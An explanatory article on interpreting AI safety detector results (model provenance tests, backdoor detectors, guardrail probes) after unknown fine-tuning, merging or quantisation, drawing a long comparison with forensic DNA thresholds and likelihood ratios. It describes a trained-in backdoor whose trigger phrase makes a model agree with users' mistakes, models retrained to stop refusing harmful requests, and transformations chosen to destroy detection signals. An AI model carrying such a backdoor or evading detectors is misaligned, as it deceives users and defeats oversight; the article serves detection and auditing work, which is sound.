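# Reporting the results of AI safety detectors after unknown changes to models and text

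## What does a detector measure once a model or text has been changed?

In AI safety, a detector is a statistical test for a trace of some fact about a model or a text. People use detectors to decide whether one AI model descends from another, whether a particular model wrote a text, and whether a model has a hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it. The trace, called the signal, can be a pattern in word choice, a similarity between two sets of weights (the numbers that make up a model), or an odd response to a particular phrase. After the signal arises and before an examiner looks for it, other people may retrain the model, blend it with others or compress it, or they may reword and cut the text. The examiner often does not know which changes they made or how extensive those changes were.

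An auditor receives a model with 1.4 billion parameters and suspects that it began as Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data is available in training order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, so a descendant of Pythia should assign slightly higher probability to the later passages. The auditor tests 100,000 passages and gets a p-value of 0.027, which means that an unrelated model would produce a correlation this strong between probability and training order about 27 times in a thousand.

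The model that scored 0.027 is known to be a published fine-tune of Pythia. But another published fine-tune, a finance model, scored 0.64, which wrongly suggests no relation. Six models with no link to the training orders under test all scored above 0.1, as they should. However, in several dozen other comparisons where no link existed, chance produced scores of 0.014 and 0.016, both lower than 0.027.

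Such weak results were the exception. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than forty fine-tuned models, and all but six gave p-values of about one in a hundred million or less. The three models with the weakest results had changed a great deal. Their average prediction error on the kind of text they were originally trained on had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. An auditor who does not know a suspect model's history cannot say beforehand whether it is an easy case or has changed as much as these three.

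### What the claim is about, and what people do to models and text

A claim that one model came from another needs a definition of descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantised or merged. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. A model can also have several parents, so *Provable Model Provenance Set* (2026) criticises origin tests that name only one. Origin claims about text are harder, because the examiner may have only the text and no way to query the model that produced it.

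A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. In an example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the model agrees with the user's mistake. This false agreement is the payload. Somebody testing the model without knowing the trigger would have to guess it, and the model's output may contain very few clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free generations from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have set it off.

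Other trained-in behaviours need no trigger. For instance, someone may have trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for such changes in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that separate claims about images and video draw on separate evidence. The same is true of models. For example, a model fine-tuned from a backdoored parent can lose the backdoor during fine-tuning, so a test showing that it descends from that parent would not establish whether it still has the backdoor.

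A transformation is any change someone makes after the signal arose. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which can change the weights a little or a lot. Merging computes new weights from those of two or more models, often as a weighted mix; *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varied one parent model's share from 0.1 to 0.9. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that one merged model, Evollm-jp-7b, still resembled all three of its parents. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory.

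Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The student may learn much of the other model's behaviour without copying any of its weights, so before testing, the auditor has to decide whether such a student counts as a descendant. Paraphrase rewrites a text while keeping its meaning. One easy method is back-translation, and *From Bits to Beliefs* used it to reword its test questions, translating them from English to German and back. Shortening a text just leaves fewer words to count.

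### Four ways a change can affect the evidence

A transformation can weaken the signal a detector measures. The retention, ε, is the share of the signal that remains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one check on a Llama model, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports a score for harmful content of 5.67 before and 5.42 after the weights were quantised to 4 bits. If that score is the signal, ε is about 0.96.

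Whether a given retention is good enough depends on how innocent cases score. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that rank highest in two models' internal states on 250 fixed questions. A model and its own 4-bit version overlapped by 0.82 to 0.85, only slightly above the 0.81 reached by the most similar pair of different models in the comparison pool. Merging can do more damage. *FPEdit* (2025) tested fingerprints that a developer plants in a model on purpose and found that fewer survived as the clean model's share of the merge increased.

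A transformation can also remove the signal, so that ε is 0 and no amount of extra testing helps. Removal is hard to distinguish from a signal that is too small for the test to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to recognise a Pythia checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from text alone. With 640,000 tokens, or word pieces, from the unmodified checkpoint, the text was too short for the test and the median p-value was 0.30. With thirty times as much text, 19.2 million tokens, from a version trained for another 43,000 steps, it was 0.29. The second result does not mean that the trace had gone from the weights. When they could query the model directly, they still found a correlation after 70,000 further steps, with a p-value around 10⁻⁶⁶.

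Third, a change can create a pattern in innocent cases similar to the one the detector looks for. Without rescaling, Khilar's weight-based backdoor test flagged two of six clean models whose makers had used a different training recipe. A different learning rate (the size of each training step) had changed the size of their weight updates. Rescaling the updates before the comparison cleared all six models.

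Common training data has the same effect even without any later change, since it can give two models a high similarity score when they are not related by descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data chose the same next word for 79.8% of test prompts, while a true fine-tune matched its parent on only 77.1%. Wu and colleagues saw the same ordering with a different measure, which gave 0.48 for independent models with identical data and 0.39 for fine-tunes of a common base.

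Finally, a change can shift the detector's scale while leaving the signal largely intact. The clearest measurements come from a different sort of detector, a guardrail probe, which reads a model's activations to flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another pair of models, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Yet the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, and the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one never changed by more than 0.006.

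If a change shifts a detector's scores, the threshold can be reset using innocent cases that went through the same change. Shire and Kim did this with stored harmless prompts and returned the false alarm rate to its target in the nine comparisons from their first round. In other settings, the detector also gets worse at ranking harmful cases above innocent ones, which a new threshold can't fix. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that the same kind of reset after fine-tuning raised average accuracy, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally, from 0.602 to 0.713, where chance is 0.5. The misplaced threshold therefore explained only part of the damage. An auditor with one suspect model is in a worse position than either team, because a guardrail's operator can run harmless prompts through the new model, but the auditor can't get a set of unrelated models that went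 through the suspect's unknown history.

### False positives, p-values and likelihood ratios

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of cases it flags among those without the property. Its detection rate, also called sensitivity, recall or power, is the share it flags among those with the property. A stricter threshold lowers both, so neither figure means much without the other. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports a detection rate of 87.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% for its origin test on 770 pairs of models. Of these pairs, 98 were true relatives and 672 were not, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about seven false positives.

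A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the property were absent. The auditor's p-value of 0.027 therefore does not mean there is a 97.3% chance that the model came from Pythia, and the p-value alone is not enough to calculate that chance.

For that one needs a likelihood ratio (LR), the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative:

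LR = P(evidence | derived) / P(evidence | not derived)

*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes it as similarity over typicality. The top line measures how well the evidence fits the suspected source, and the bottom line how common such evidence is in the relevant population. Prior odds are the odds on the claim before the test, and Bayes' rule updates them by multiplication:

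posterior odds = LR × prior odds

Suppose the other facts of the case make the odds 1 to 100 that the suspect model descends from Pythia, and the test yields a likelihood ratio (LR) of 40. This means the test result is 40 times more probable if the model descends from Pythia than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 40 gives 40 to 100, a probability of 40/140, or about 29%, so the model is still more likely than not to be unrelated.

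Lawyers call the mistake of ignoring the prior odds the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) works through a murder case in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. The likelihood ratio is 101, based on a guess at how many zippers were in the state that year. The prior odds that the pull came from the victim's jacket were 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are roughly 1 to 5 million. Cuellar recommends that the expert report the likelihood ratio and that the judge or jury supply the prior odds.

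Most detectors do not output a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) points out that the leading methods for attributing texts to authors produce similarity scores, and that all of them need a separate step to convert scores into ratios. That step is meant to achieve calibration, which means that the strength of evidence a system reports matches how often such reports turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated system is tested on equal numbers of true and innocent cases, then among the cases for which it reports a likelihood ratio of 40, the true ones should outnumber the innocent ones by about forty to one. A conversion fitted on unmodified models can fail on modified ones for any of the reasons above.

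### Why the two error rates are not equally knowable

The false-positive rate depends on innocent cases, so an auditor can sometimes know it exactly, whatever happened to the suspect. In the Pythia test, for example, if the developer shuffled the training data at random, a model with no connection to that training run cannot reflect the shuffle, however its owner built it and whether or not they later merged or compressed it. The auditor can reshuffle the list of passages many times, recompute the correlation each time, and count how often it is at least as strong as the correlation with the real order. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that the resulting p-value is exact so long as the original shuffle was random.

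Many tests lack such a guarantee. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check how often a suspect model's next word matches the suspected parent's, and compare that with its match rate against control models, which are similar in purpose to the suspected parent but clearly not ancestors of the suspect. A low p-value is evidence that the suspect is more similar to the parent than to any control, which could be due to descent or to shared training data. On the larger of their two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the detection rate from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up small resemblances that did not come from descent. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this method to the two separately trained Pythia models, it wrongly rejected independence,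 with a p-value of about 0.00001.

The detection rate is a bigger problem because it depends on the change, which the auditor doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues' 87.8% is an average over the instruction-tuned, fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models in their collection, and a collection with more heavily fine-tuned models would have given a different figure. Published figures are also weighted towards further fine-tuning, which has historically been the main robustness benchmark for many fingerprinting methods, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025).

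A detector's result can depend more on the prompt format than on the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tested the word-matching method of Nikolić and colleagues on the same models with different prompt formats. When they queried each model in its usual format, the method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 55.6% of the time, barely better than chance. When they used raw prompts for both models in a pair, the figure was 98.8%.

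A likelihood ratio needs both rates, so it inherits the weakness of the detection rate. Jia and colleagues give an example in which 1% of items have the property, the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 48% of its flags are then correct. The LR of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 90. Keep the 1% false-positive rate fixed, as an exact test would, and let an unknown transformation lower the detection rate:

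| Detection rate after the change | LR of a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 48% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 50 | 34% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

An auditor who knows the false-positive rate exactly still cannot tell which row applies. The known rate does limit how strong the evidence from a flag can be. No detector catches more than 100% of true cases, so the LR cannot exceed 100 here. But the known rate does not guarantee that a clean result is informative. At a detection rate of 5%, a clean result lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.96%. Nikolić and colleagues state that a negative from their test may mean either that there is no derivation or that the test lacked the power to find it.

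### Why compare this with forensic DNA?

Forensic DNA analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. A crime-scene sample may contain very little DNA, heat and damp may have broken it up, and nobody recorded what happened to it. The measured profile can miss parts of the true one and include spurious parts. Laboratories tried fixed thresholds for weak signals, then statistical models of the missing parts, and have argued at length over how to validate both. Cuellar notes that American forensic scientists have used likelihood ratios primarily for DNA.

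The comparison with degraded DNA is limited in at least two ways. First, heat and damp damage a DNA sample regardless of which parts a laboratory tests, whereas someone who has taken a model without permission may choose transformations because they destroy the signal. Zhang and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues both limit their main results to owners who do not attempt this, so their detection rates do not cover deliberate evasion. Second, DNA breaks down by much the same chemistry every year, so a laboratory can degrade known samples and study the outcome. Developers keep inventing ways to merge, compress and retrain models, so a detection rate measured on last year's collection of methods may not cover the one used on the suspect model.

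## How did DNA laboratories use thresholds for weak signals?

A forensic DNA profile is a short list of numbers that describes a person's DNA at up to about two dozen places. An analyst compares the list from a crime-scene sample with the list from a suspect. If the sample holds very little DNA, or the DNA has broken up, its list can be incomplete even when the suspect left the sample. *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, 2024) describes how incomplete lists became common. Early cases relied on sizable blood or semen stains, but more sensitive methods later let laboratories test traces too small to see. For years, analysts handled these weak results by drawing two threshold lines on a chart and treating each signal according to which lines it cleared.

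### From a stain to a chart of peaks

Each place in the DNA that a laboratory tests is called a locus (plural loci). At each locus, a short sequence of DNA letters, usually four, repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats differs between people. Each version is called an allele and is named for its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so someone might have alleles 12 and 14 at one locus, where they are a heterozygote, and two copies of allele 9 at another, where they are a homozygote.

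A few cells contain too little DNA to measure directly, so the laboratory first copies the loci with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Each cycle of heating and cooling can at most double the number of copies, so 28 cycles can turn one molecule into about 270 million. An instrument then sorts the copies by length and detects a fluorescent dye attached to them, showing each length as a peak. Peak heights, measured in relative fluorescence units (RFU), are approximately proportional to the amount of usable DNA from the donor, as Bieber, Buckleton and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of forensic DNA mixture evidence*.

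With plenty of DNA, a person with alleles 12 and 14 produces two peaks of similar height, and a person with two copies of 12 produces one peak about twice as tall. A lone weak peak at 12 could come from a person with two copies of 12, or from a person with 12 and 14 whose 14 failed to appear, which is called drop-out. In drop-in, one or two alleles appear that do not belong to the sample. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *The Interpretation of DNA Evidence (Including Low-Template DNA)* (2020) attributes this to stray DNA fragments landing in a tube. The copying process also makes small false peaks, called stutter, usually one repeat shorter than the true allele.

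### Why true peaks go missing

Much of the variation comes from chance in which molecules enter the reaction. Suppose an extract contains six copies of each allele and the analyst transfers half the liquid to the PCR tube. The chance that all six copies of a given allele stay behind is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A profile with twenty heterozygous loci has forty alleles, so the chance that at least one is missing from the tube is about 47%. With twenty copies of each allele, that chance would be about 4 in 100,000. Alleles that reach the tube can still start in unequal numbers, such as one copy of one and five of the other, and PCR carries that imbalance into the peak heights.

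*Validation and Thresholds* (Coble, 2013) describes experiments at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on three DNA samples that were heterozygous (had two different alleles) at every locus tested. The team tested each sample at ten different amounts, ten times per amount. Drop-out, the failure to detect an allele, was common at 30 to 50 picograms (trillionths of a gram), roughly the DNA of five to eight cells. The tallest peak whose partner was missing reached 274 relative fluorescence units (RFU).

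Degradation removes DNA in a more regular pattern, with long fragments disappearing first. PCR can copy a stretch of DNA only if it is unbroken. If breaks fall at random and half of all 100-letter stretches survive, only one in sixteen 400-letter stretches will, because all four 100-letter parts must be intact. The peaks on the chart therefore get shorter as the fragments get longer, which analysts call a degradation slope or ski slope. It lets them see some of the damage in the profile itself, although the Forensic Science Regulator cautions that nobody can verify whether drop-out or drop-in occurred in a given crime-scene profile.

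### Two lines on the chart

Analysts use the analytical threshold to decide whether a peak is real. They disregard anything below it because they cannot reliably tell it from instrument noise. A laboratory can set the threshold by running blank samples and measuring the noise. The 2010 guidelines of the American Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods give an example rule, which sets the threshold at twice the distance between the highest peak and the lowest trough in the noise.

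The threshold depends heavily on the rule used to set it. Coble lists five methods for the same dye and instrument setting. The three that use blanks give thresholds of 4, 7 and 20 RFU, and the two that use samples with a range of DNA amounts give 31 and 39 RFU. Measurements in Butler's *Introduction to Interpretation Issues* (2013) may explain part of the gap, because they show that the background is noisier when the tube contains a lot of DNA than when it contains none. A threshold set only on blanks can therefore be too low for a real sample.

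Analysts use the higher stochastic threshold to judge whether a peak that is clearly real could be missing its partner. They assume that a lone peak above this threshold in a single-person sample means two copies of the same allele, but if the peak is below it, they allow that a second allele may have dropped out. Butler's illustrative values are 30 RFU for the analytical threshold and 200 RFU for the stochastic threshold. With these values, an analyst would ignore a lone peak of 20 RFU at allele 12, read one of 120 RFU as "12 and possibly something else", and read one of 300 RFU as "12 and 12".

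Bieber and colleagues describe three ways to set this second threshold, all of which need samples from known people. The simplest is to dilute the DNA until alleles start to drop out, record the peak height of each remaining allele whose partner has dropped out, and set the threshold at or near the tallest of these peaks. A larger experiment tends to produce a taller peak, so a threshold that none exceeded in 100 profiles may be exceeded in 1,000.

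Another method is based on how unequal two partner peaks can be. The laboratory fits a curve that covers 99.5% of the measured pairs, then calculates how tall one peak must be for its partner to stay above the analytical threshold. At that height, the remaining risk of drop-out is about 0.5%.

The third starts from the risk the laboratory will accept, α, and solves for the threshold T:

ln(α / (1 − α)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(T)

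The two constants come from a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of drop-out falls as peaks get taller. Butler reproduces a risk curve on which a heterozygote's second allele is missing about 22% of the time when the surviving peak is 75 RFU, and 7% of the time when it is 100 RFU. Two points are too few to set a real threshold, but fitting the equation to them shows the trade-off. The threshold is about 155 RFU for a 1% risk of drop-out, the most that Bieber and colleagues consider reasonable. Lowering the risk to 0.1% raises the threshold to about 256 RFU, which makes every lone peak between those heights uncertain.

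Even this method does not give the exact risk, because its estimate depends on the peak height expected from the whole profile, while analysts apply the threshold to one observed peak. Bieber and colleagues warn that the real risk is then higher than the estimate by an unknown amount. They had not tested the three methods against each other and do not recommend one over the others.

In practice, laboratories reduce all of this to a single number in a manual. One laboratory's *Procedure for GeneMapper ID-X and STR Interpretation with PowerPlex Fusion* (2020) sets the stochastic threshold at 180 RFU for one kit and an 18-second injection into the instrument. It exempts one locus, DYS391, which is on the Y chromosome and so normally has no second allele that could go undetected.

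### The argument over fixed lines

A written threshold is a simple rule that should lead two analysts with the same chart to treat a peak the same way, and an outsider can check whether they did. Butler quotes from a 2012 meeting in Rome, where the geneticist Bruce Budowle compared thresholds to speed limits, which exist for safety. The statistician David Balding said an ideal analysis would never use them, but accepted them as a simplification if calibration data support them. Peter Gill, a pioneer of forensic DNA, wanted laboratories at least to attach a level of risk to the threshold. He said a low stochastic threshold produces more wrong genotypes and a high one produces more inconclusive results.

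The main objection to a threshold is that it imposes a sudden cutoff on evidence that changes gradually. On the curve fitted above, the risk of drop-out is about 0.3% at both 199 and 201 RFU, but a laboratory with a threshold of 200 RFU would treat a peak of 199 like one of 60 and a peak of 201 like one of 2,000. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong genotypes but discards more usable information.

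The right threshold also depends on the equipment. In Coble's data for one kit, the stochastic threshold was about 170 RFU on an older model of instrument and about 800 on a newer one. A laboratory that switched to the newer model and kept the old threshold would trust lone peaks that were far too weak. Extra PCR cycles have a similar effect, since two more can make a peak up to four times taller without adding any DNA to the sample. Coble warns that such sensitive settings can produce peaks above 1,000 RFU whose partners are missing.

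Thresholds are even harder to apply to mixtures, because if two people share an allele, their contributions add up to one taller peak. That peak can exceed the stochastic threshold even when neither person's share would alone. Bieber and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a locus is safe to use whenever all its visible peaks are above the threshold. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator no longer sees a need for stochastic thresholds, because laboratories there use software that accounts for possible drop-out. The laboratories still use analytical thresholds to filter out noise.

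### Why leaving out a locus can hurt an innocent suspect

An analyst who decides that an allele may be missing then has to decide how to treat that locus in the statistics. For mixtures, American laboratories mostly used the combined probability of inclusion (CPI), the share of the population that the analyst would include as possible contributors. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the population frequencies of the alleles seen at each locus, squares each total, and multiplies the results across loci. If the visible alleles at a locus make up 40% of the population's alleles, 16% of people would be included at that locus. With two such loci, about 2.6% would be included.

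CPI has no term for a missing allele, so the analyst must leave out any locus where drop-out is reasonably possible. Including such a locus can grossly overstate the evidence. *When Checks and Balances Fail* (2017), a Texas Forensic Science Commission presentation on crime-laboratory errors, reports recalculations made after laboratories changed their mixture protocols. One CPI figure went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

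Omitting a locus is cautious only if that locus would have counted against the suspect, and it may have counted in the suspect's favour. Omission looks cautious because it makes the match less impressive. In the example above, dropping one of the two loci raises the share of people included from 2.6% to 16%.

Suppose a sample from one person shows a lone peak of 100 RFU at allele 12, and a suspect has alleles 12 and 14. If the suspect left the sample, the 14 must have dropped out, which on Butler's curve happens about 7% of the time. If allele 12 makes up 30% of the alleles in the population, 9% of people have two copies and would produce this result without drop-out. Another 42% have one copy, and if their other allele drops out 7% of the time, they add about 3%. A random stranger would therefore produce the lone 12 about 12% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.07/0.12, or about 0.59,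 so the result is more probable if a stranger left the sample. This simplified calculation ignores differences in how tall the peak should be for each person.

Leaving out the locus has the same effect as setting that ratio to 1. One locus makes little difference, but five independent loci like this would together favour the stranger by about fourteen to one, and the analyst would have discarded all five. Butler criticises CPI as "only conservative for guilty suspects". Bieber and colleagues tell analysts to inspect omitted loci for evidence that rules a suspect out. That helps when the mismatch is decisive, but weaker evidence in the suspect's favour still gets no weight.

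A Texas robbery case shows how much the method can matter. In 2014 a laboratory could not exclude the defendant as a contributor to DNA from three shirt pockets, and reported CPI figures of 1 in 87,950, 1 in 22,480 and 1 in 2.67 million. The Texas Forensic Science Commission reports that about eighteen months later, a reanalysis with software that models drop-out excluded him from the first two pockets. For the third, the figure became 1 in 5.27 trillion, which is much stronger evidence against him. Omitted loci may not explain the whole change, because the software also uses peak heights, which the CPI formula leaves out.

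For single-person samples, some analysts kept the doubtful locus and used a shortcut called the 2p rule. They estimated the share of people with at least one copy of the visible allele. If p is the allele's frequency, that share is p² + 2p(1 − p), or 2p − p². Rounding it up to 2p seems to favor the suspect slightly.

In the example, 2p is 60%, so the rule gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 in favour of the prosecution. The fuller calculation gave evidence of about the same strength in favour of the defence. The rule overstates how common the allele is, which helps the suspect, but it also assumes that the suspect's 14 would drop out, which was only 7% likely. The rule would be cautious, as intended, if the peak were so weak that its partner would almost always drop out. Bieber and colleagues say the rule was designed for single-person samples with strong support for drop-out,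 and that using it with CPI is invalid.

### The Austin police laboratory

The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Commission Investigative Reports* include one on the DNA section of the Austin police laboratory, published on 8 July 2016. The commission wrote in a letter, reported by the Austin Chronicle that summer, that the laboratory's scientists had misunderstood the guidelines on thresholds since 2010. The commission's 2017 presentation confirms that the laboratory based its stochastic threshold solely on the amount of DNA used in PCR, not on the height of the peaks.

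The commission objected that if a sample contains 0.3 nanograms of DNA from several people, each of them contributed less than 0.3. Coble gives the example of a 0.25-nanogram sample with DNA from two people in a three-to-one ratio. It holds the DNA of about 27 cells from one person and 9 from the other, and he expects chance effects below 20 cells. The second person's alleles can therefore drop out even when the total amount of DNA looks adequate. The commission concluded that Austin's rule amounted to having no stochastic threshold, and it knew of no other laboratory that used a similar rule.

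The laboratory had tested the rule on only four samples. Its analysts also used the known profiles of the people involved to judge whether alleles had dropped out. In one mixture from at least three people, they used only the loci that matched the person of interest and marked others as inconclusive. This removes results that might have cleared someone. Bieber and colleagues require analysts to decide, where possible, which loci qualify before comparing them with a suspect's profile.

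The Austin case also weakens the argument that thresholds are easy to audit. The laboratory defended itself partly by saying that auditors had approved it. An auditor can confirm that analysts follow a written rule without noticing that the rule measures the wrong thing. The commission stresses that accreditation does not show that a laboratory's methods for mixtures are valid.

It is harder to say how many results the threshold spoiled. Reason's *Austin Police Botch Nearly 1,400 DNA Cases* reports that the laboratory's problems may have affected that many cases. CAPDS (2016), a local organisation of defence lawyers with an interest in reopening convictions, estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 people had been convicted at least partly on the laboratory's work. Neither figure isolates the threshold's effect. The commission also found contamination and poor documentation, and Austin Monitor's *Austin's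 DNA lab has had issues for years* (2020) reports that outside consultants identified more than four dozen factors behind the closure.

### What carries over to AI detectors

Setting a detector's cutoff on unmodified models or unedited text is similar to setting a laboratory's threshold on clean DNA. The cutoff has a known error rate on the material used to set it, but that rate may not hold for material that somebody has since changed. For example, the guardrail probe in the previous section produced many more false alarms after a model update.

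A threshold set on clean samples may still be valid. Critics raised the same worry about DNA laboratories, which often tested pristine samples from one person and then applied the results to casework mixtures. Coble cites a 2012 comparison by Bright and colleagues that found no difference between pristine and casework samples in the balance between partner peaks or in the estimated proportions of a mixture. Researchers had to compare the two kinds of sample directly to learn that these measurements carried over.

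Treating any text above a minimum number of words as suitable for testing would be a mistake similar to Austin's, because the length of a text, like the total DNA in a tube, does not measure how much of the relevant signal is left. In the Pythia experiments, text from a further-trained model gave no clearer result than a sample one-thirtieth as long from the unmodified checkpoint. Under a minimum-length rule, the longer text would still have been considered more suitable.

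## How does probabilistic genotyping treat missing signals, and why can programs disagree?

Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how probable a DNA profile would be if a particular person had contributed to it, and how probable it would be if they had not. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio. An analyst using a stochastic threshold had to decide whether an allele could be missing. The software gives that possibility a probability and includes it in the likelihood ratio, so laboratories can keep the doubtful loci they used to leave out. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, count over a dozen such programs, and their results do not always match. In one drug case, two programs' results for the same plastic bag differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

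### A probability in place of a cutoff

In earlier methods, the numerator of the LR at a locus in a single-person sample was 1 if the suspect's alleles matched the stain and 0 if they did not. In *DNA commission of the International Society of Forensic Genetics*, Gill, Gusmão and colleagues (2012) explain how to let it take any value between 0 and 1. Their method requires the probability that a given allele drops out (D) and the probability that a stray allele drops in (C).

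Laboratories estimate C from blank samples. If n blanks produce x stray alleles, C is x/n, and the probability that a particular allele drops in is C times that allele's frequency in the population. This works only for one or two stray alleles per profile, each from a different source. Several stray alleles from the same person are contamination, and the analyst has to treat that person as another contributor.

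Analysts estimate the drop-out probability, D, from samples with known donors, using the same kind of logistic regression that some laboratories used to set thresholds. In an example from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, with 495 heterozygous loci from 55 samples, the partner of a 50 RFU peak was missing about 45% of the time. The fitted risk was 3% at 150 RFU and 0.04% at 250 RFU. With this method, analysts don't have to choose a peak height above which they treat drop-out as impossible.

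### One locus worked through

Suppose a stain from one person shows a single peak at allele 16, and the suspect has alleles 16 and 18. If we ignore drop-in for now and the suspect left the stain, the 18 dropped out and the 16 did not. This has probability D(1 − D), where D is the probability that an allele drops out.

If a stranger left it, there are two main possibilities. The stranger may have two copies of 16, as a share p² of the population does, where p is the frequency of allele 16. At least one copy then has to survive, which has probability 1 − D². Or the stranger has one 16 and some other allele, as a share 2p(1 − p) does, and the other allele dropped out. Putting these together gives

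LR = D(1 − D) / [p²(1 − D²) + 2p(1 − p)D(1 − D)]

With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Drop-out probability D | LR for the suspect as donor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 |

The 2p rule gives 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 on every row. The formula approaches 5 only as D approaches 1, so here the rule always favours the prosecution, and below a D of about 0.012 it turns evidence for the defence into evidence against it. (The simpler calculation in the previous section assumed that a person with two copies always shows a peak, which is why it left room for the rule to be cautious when drop-out was nearly certain.)

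Gill and colleagues halve the D² term because two copies of an allele can each be too weak to detect and still add up to a visible peak. That changes the top row from 4.8 to 4.7.

In the Norwegian figures, the LR depends heavily on the height of the peak. With the same p, a lone 16 gives an LR of about 4.7 at 50 RFU and 1.9 at 150 RFU. At 250 RFU the LR is 0.04, or 25 to 1 in favour of a stranger, because when one allele gives a peak that tall, the person's other allele almost never goes undetected.

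Drop-in matters when the stain contains an allele the suspect lacks. If the stain shows 16 and 19, the suspect can be the donor only if the 18 dropped out and a 19 dropped in. If D is 0.1, C is 0.05 and both visible alleles have a frequency of 0.1, the LR is about 0.03. An analyst using the older approach would exclude the suspect or call the locus inconclusive. Excluding the suspect sets the LR to 0, which no amount of agreement at other loci can outweigh. Calling the locus inconclusive discards evidence of about 35 to 1 in the suspect's favour.

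*Calculating the Weight of Evidence in Low-Template Forensic DNA Casework* (Lohmueller and Rudin, 2013) describes a case in which the defence used a drop-out model. Four bloodstains had similar mixed profiles, each with the victim's DNA and a faint second contributor's. The defence proposed that the second contributor was the defendant's mistress. Lohmueller and Rudin estimated drop-out from the government laboratory's own validation data, so the defence did not have to choose a value of D itself. They found the profile from one stain at least 47 billion times more probable if she was the minor contributor than if an unrelated person was. The ratio would be much smaller if the alternative were a close relative of hers, and it does not show how or when her DNA got there.

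An AI auditor could in principle build a similar curve if some measurable feature of the suspect model predicted how much signal to expect. One candidate is prediction error, which rose sharply in the three Pythia models with the weakest results. But three models are far too few to fit a curve, and models retrained by a new method might not follow it.

### Alleles alone, or peak heights as well

The formula above uses only the list of alleles that appeared. Programs built this way, such as LRmix and Lab Retriever, are called qualitative or semi-continuous. An analyst can still use peak heights to choose D, but the program does not model them. Programs that do model peak heights, such as STRmix, EuroForMix and TrueAllele, are called quantitative or continuous.

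Both qualitative and quantitative programs consider every set of genotypes that could explain the profile. They give each set a weight, the probability of the observed data if people with those genotypes had contributed. The program multiplies each weight by the probability of that set under the prosecution's hypothesis, adds up the results, and divides the total by the corresponding sum for the defence's hypothesis. In a qualitative program, the weight is a product of drop-out and drop-in probabilities, while in a quantitative one it depends on how close the observed peak heights are to those the genotypes should produce.

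A two-person mixture might have peaks of about 1,000 RFU at alleles 12 and 14 and about 200 RFU at 16 and 18. A qualitative program with the same D for both people gives equal weight to every way of dividing the four alleles into two pairs. A quantitative program gives nearly all the weight to one person having 12 and 14 and the other having 16 and 18. A suspect with 12 and 16 would therefore get a very low LR from the quantitative program but would be a reasonable candidate under the qualitative one.

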